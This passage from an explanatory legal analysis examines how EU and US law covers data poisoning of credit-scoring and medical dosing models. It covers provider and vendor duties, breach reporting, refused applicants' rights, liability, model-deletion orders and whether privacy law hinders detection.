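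Neither article sets a poisoning rate that a model must withstand or a test it must pass. One provider might run TRIM over its records and another might check a sample against the original files, and both could argue they had complied. European standards are supposed to fill in the details.

A lender's existing credit model can also be exempt from these duties. Under Article 111, the Act covers a private company's existing high-risk system only if its design changes significantly after the start date, so a model installed in November 2027 would be exempt at first. Because the article does not define a significant change, it is unclear whether refitting the same model on new records each quarter would end the exemption. If it would not, an exempt model could be trained on false records every quarter.

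Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider and whoever supplies its tools, services or components, so that the provider gets the information it needs to comply. The article does not mention data sets, but a data vendor probably counts as supplying a service. The duty will apply to credit and hiring systems from December 2027, and a breach can then bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Publishers of free open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model, so the duty would not cover the publisher of a small tampered image model.

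The AI Act's requirements for medical software may change. The European Union has told the Commission to specify by August 2027 where existing product law protects people at least as well as the Act. In those areas, the Commission may limit the Act's requirements, including those on poisoning.

Since 2023, makers of internet-connected medical devices in the United States have had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 on AI in devices lists data poisoning among the threats to consider. A simple warfarin formula might not be covered by these rules, because US law does not treat some software as a device if a clinician can check the basis of its recommendation. The clinician could check the formula's weights, but not whether false records had shifted them.

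The NSA's guidance on AI data security is voluntary. Nobody can sue a lender merely for ignoring it, though a court might treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

Colorado's AI act does not require anyone to secure training data or test for poisoning. It replaced a broader 2024 law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026), which never took effect and would have required risk-management programmes and impact assessments. Developers must now describe the categories of data they trained on and the system's known limitations, and tell their customers about important updates. But a description such as "credit-bureau files from 2018 and 2019" would be accurate whether or not the data had been poisoned.

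The Colorado General Assembly also exempted medical devices that the FDA oversees and, except in hiring, most hospitals and other organisations covered by the federal health-privacy law HIPAA. It gave the attorney general $46,190 to carry out the act for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post.

Even that work cannot start yet. The state adopted its detailed rules on 19 November, and the AI company xAI, which is challenging the act in federal court, has 28 days from then to ask for an order blocking it. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the attorney general may not enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that request. The attorney general's office has also promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making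 Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that this promise is not binding. If the office keeps its promise, a lender that unknowingly uses a poisoned model is an unlikely target. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) notes that California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's act.

### When someone steals or alters records

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines a personal data breach as a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. An attacker who changes real borrowers' labels from "repaid" to "defaulted" therefore causes a breach, even without copying anything. Adding invented borrowers probably doesn't count as a breach, because those records aren't about real people.

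After a breach, the lender must tell its regulator within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the borrowers whose records the attacker changed. The lender has no duty under these articles to tell the applicants whom its retrained model refused.

The European Commission has proposed to extend the GDPR deadline for reporting data breaches to 96 hours and to require reports only of high-risk breaches. A parliamentary committee was still considering the proposal in July 2026, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. Lexgo reports that the EU's data-protection authorities broadly support this part of the proposal. But a lender might decide that 40 altered labels in an old training table posed no high risk to the borrowers concerned, and the regulator would never hear about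 the changes.

Inference attacks raise the question of whether a model itself contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely either that someone could extract data about the people it was trained on or that queries could produce such data, even by accident. Regulators should consider every method someone is reasonably likely to use, and the opinion lists membership inference and model inversion among the attacks to test.

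Most of the 2014 warfarin result would not count against the model under this test, because it came from a general biological pattern. The 3 points that came from patients' own records might count, but the board gives no numerical threshold. A nearest-neighbour model could hardly pass, since it stores the records themselves. If a model fails the test, a thief who copies it has taken personal data, and its owner may have to report a breach even though the original table is safe.

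The Commission's proposal would also have narrowed the definition of personal data. In March the digital-rights network EDRi (2026) reported that the member states' draft had deleted that change.

### What a refused applicant can find out

US law requires a lender to tell a refused borrower the main reasons for the decision, and these can be accurate without revealing that the model is poisoned. If the lender used a credit report, it must also name the bureau that supplied it. The borrower can then get a free copy and dispute any errors, but in this case the false records are about other people and her own file is correct.

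Colorado's act also requires a notice within 30 days that explains what part the software played. The applicant can ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the sources of the personal data it used. An August draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), accepted "credit score and length of employment" as a specific enough reason. The version number could be more useful than the reasons. One applicant could not tell from a single notice that similar applicants had been successful until version 5, but a lawyer or journalist who collected hundreds of notices could, and could then ask the lender to explain the change.

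Applicants may correct false data about themselves, but the act does not oblige a company to correct scores or predictions. They can also ask for a human review. The reviewer must have the power to overturn the decision, and must look at the primary evidence rather than simply accept the system's output. This is probably the most useful right for someone a poisoned model has refused, because a reviewer who reads her bank statements could approve her even if no one had found the false training records. If reviewers kept overturning refusals in group B, that would also give the lender an early sign that something was wrong.

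The company has to offer a review only if doing so is commercially reasonable. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that a company that refuses must support its decision with specific evidence.

In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision that seriously affects them. The exceptions are when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human review the case and can contest the result.

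The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted these rights broadly in two credit cases. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, it held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An applicant can therefore have rights against the bureau as well as the lender. The second case, decided in February 2025, involved a mobile-phone company that refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used the customer's data, and that a formula alone was not enough. It suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result.

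Such an explanation of a poisoned model would be correct but of little help. It might tell the applicant that she would have been approved if her income were 10% higher, even though the clean model would have approved her at her actual income. But if a company refuses to explain its decision because of trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see. An expert there could ask about the training data.

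The Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22, and according to Lexgo the EU's data-protection authorities fear that this would weaken the ban. Article 86 of the AI Act also provides a right to an explanation, but it covers high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

### Whom she could sue

Suppose a refused applicant learns of the poisoning anyway, from a newspaper or a former employee. The lender is the easiest party to sue, because it made the decision. She may not need to prove poisoning if she can show discrimination. Under the US legal theory of disparate impact, a lender can be liable for a rule that harms one group without good reason, even if the lender meant no harm. The invented lender's approval ratio of 0.72 would support such a claim, and the clean model would show that a fairer and more accurate rule was available.

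For a disparate-impact claim, the applicant would need approval rates by group, which many lenders do not have. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also proposed in November 2025 to end such claims under its credit rule. A claim that the lender's letter gave false reasons would probably fail, because the letter accurately describes how the model scored her.

The records the applicant needs may also be deleted before she sues. The federal credit law gives her five years to sue, but the lender only has to keep her application for 25 months. Colorado requires companies to keep compliance records for three years. The AI Act lets providers and deployers delete a system's logs after six months unless other law requires them to keep the logs longer. The hypothetical lender waits a year for its first labels, so under that rule it could delete the logs before the labels arrive.

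In the EU, anyone harmed by a breach of the GDPR can claim compensation. In a December 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the Court of Justice held that an organisation must prove its security was adequate, and that a hacker's involvement does not automatically excuse it. The ruling helps people whose records leaked. It is less clear whether it would help an applicant whose own data were safe but whom the model refused because of changes to other people's records.

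In a Colorado discrimination case, the court divides the fault between the system's deployer and its developer. If a court awarded a plaintiff $10,000 and put 70% of the fault on the lender that deployed the system, the lender would owe $7,000 and the developer $3,000. If the developer went bankrupt, the plaintiff could not collect its share from the lender unless existing law allows otherwise. If the lender used the system as the developer intended, neither company can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other.

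In Europe, a patient harmed by a poisoned dosing model has a stronger legal claim than a borrower refused a loan. The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if a company doesn't comply. A manufacturer remains liable even if an attacker contributed to the harm. But the directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, not a refused loan. The European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made fault easier to prove in other AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

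A data vendor that passed on false records has a contract with the lender but usually not with the applicant. The lender could sue the vendor and recover its losses, but it would not have to share the money with the applicant. Colorado's definition of a developer includes those who make a component for a decision system, but a table of borrower data may not count as one.

The attacker is the most clearly at fault but the hardest to sue. Altering a company's data without permission is a crime in the EU and the United States, but the attacker must be identified before he can be held responsible. The US computer-crime law also allows civil suits, but the Supreme Court has described the losses it covers as technological harms, which probably excludes a refused loan. Someone who only publishes false articles for a crawler to collect has not broken into a computer system.

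### Orders to delete a model

Regulators can also order a company to destroy a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, delete the face-recognition models it had built from customers' pictures without proper consent. In 2022 it imposed a similar order on the diet company WW over children's data. The European board's opinion allows regulators to order a company to erase a model if lesser measures, such as removing the unlawful records, are not possible.

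These orders suit cases where the company should not have had the data, such as when a rival trains a model on a stolen table. The invented lender held its genuine records lawfully, so its poisoned model would not normally qualify. Deletion would also destroy evidence a refused applicant needs, since nobody could rerun her application on the old model. A regulator could avoid this by having an independent party keep a sealed copy. The GDPR's right to erasure already has an exception for data needed in legal claims.

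### Does privacy law slow detection?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law helps poisoners of medical models. HIPAA and the GDPR restrict comparing records across patients and institutions, which can be the only way to detect a coordinated attack. In one of their scenarios, attackers spend $50,000 to $200,000 on actors who visit many clinics with scripted symptoms, and the false histories enter the records used to train later models. Each visit looks normal to the clinic, and the law protects the actors' records like any other patient's. The researchers' figures for detection delays are projections, so they do not show how much of the delay privacy law causes.

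Privacy laws leave room for security checks. The GDPR's preamble recognises network and information security as a legitimate reason to process personal data, if the processing is necessary and proportionate. HIPAA's security rule requires hospitals to protect electronic records from improper alteration. It would be odd to read either law as a ban on looking for false records. HIPAA also allows two hospitals to share information for quality checks or fraud detection if both have treated the patient. They could compare records on an actor who posed as a patient under one name at both, but not on a group of actors who each visited one hospital.

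Most of the checks that would catch the attack on the hypothetical lender, such as running the old model beside the new one, don't need data from other banks, so cost and inattention are more likely than privacy law to prevent them.

Privacy law makes it harder for institutions that share a source of false records to find the fault. The AI Act's new Article 4a lets companies use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias, including bias caused by poisoning aimed at an ethnic group. But they may not let other parties see the data, and they must delete them once they have corrected the bias. Two banks that bought records from the same vendor therefore could not pool their applicants' ethnicity data to look for a common fault, and after the deletion neither could easily recheck its old decisions by group. They could still exchange approval rates, because a percentage based on thousands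 of applicants identifies nobody. If both banks' rates for the same group fell after the same delivery of data, they would have good reason to question the vendor.
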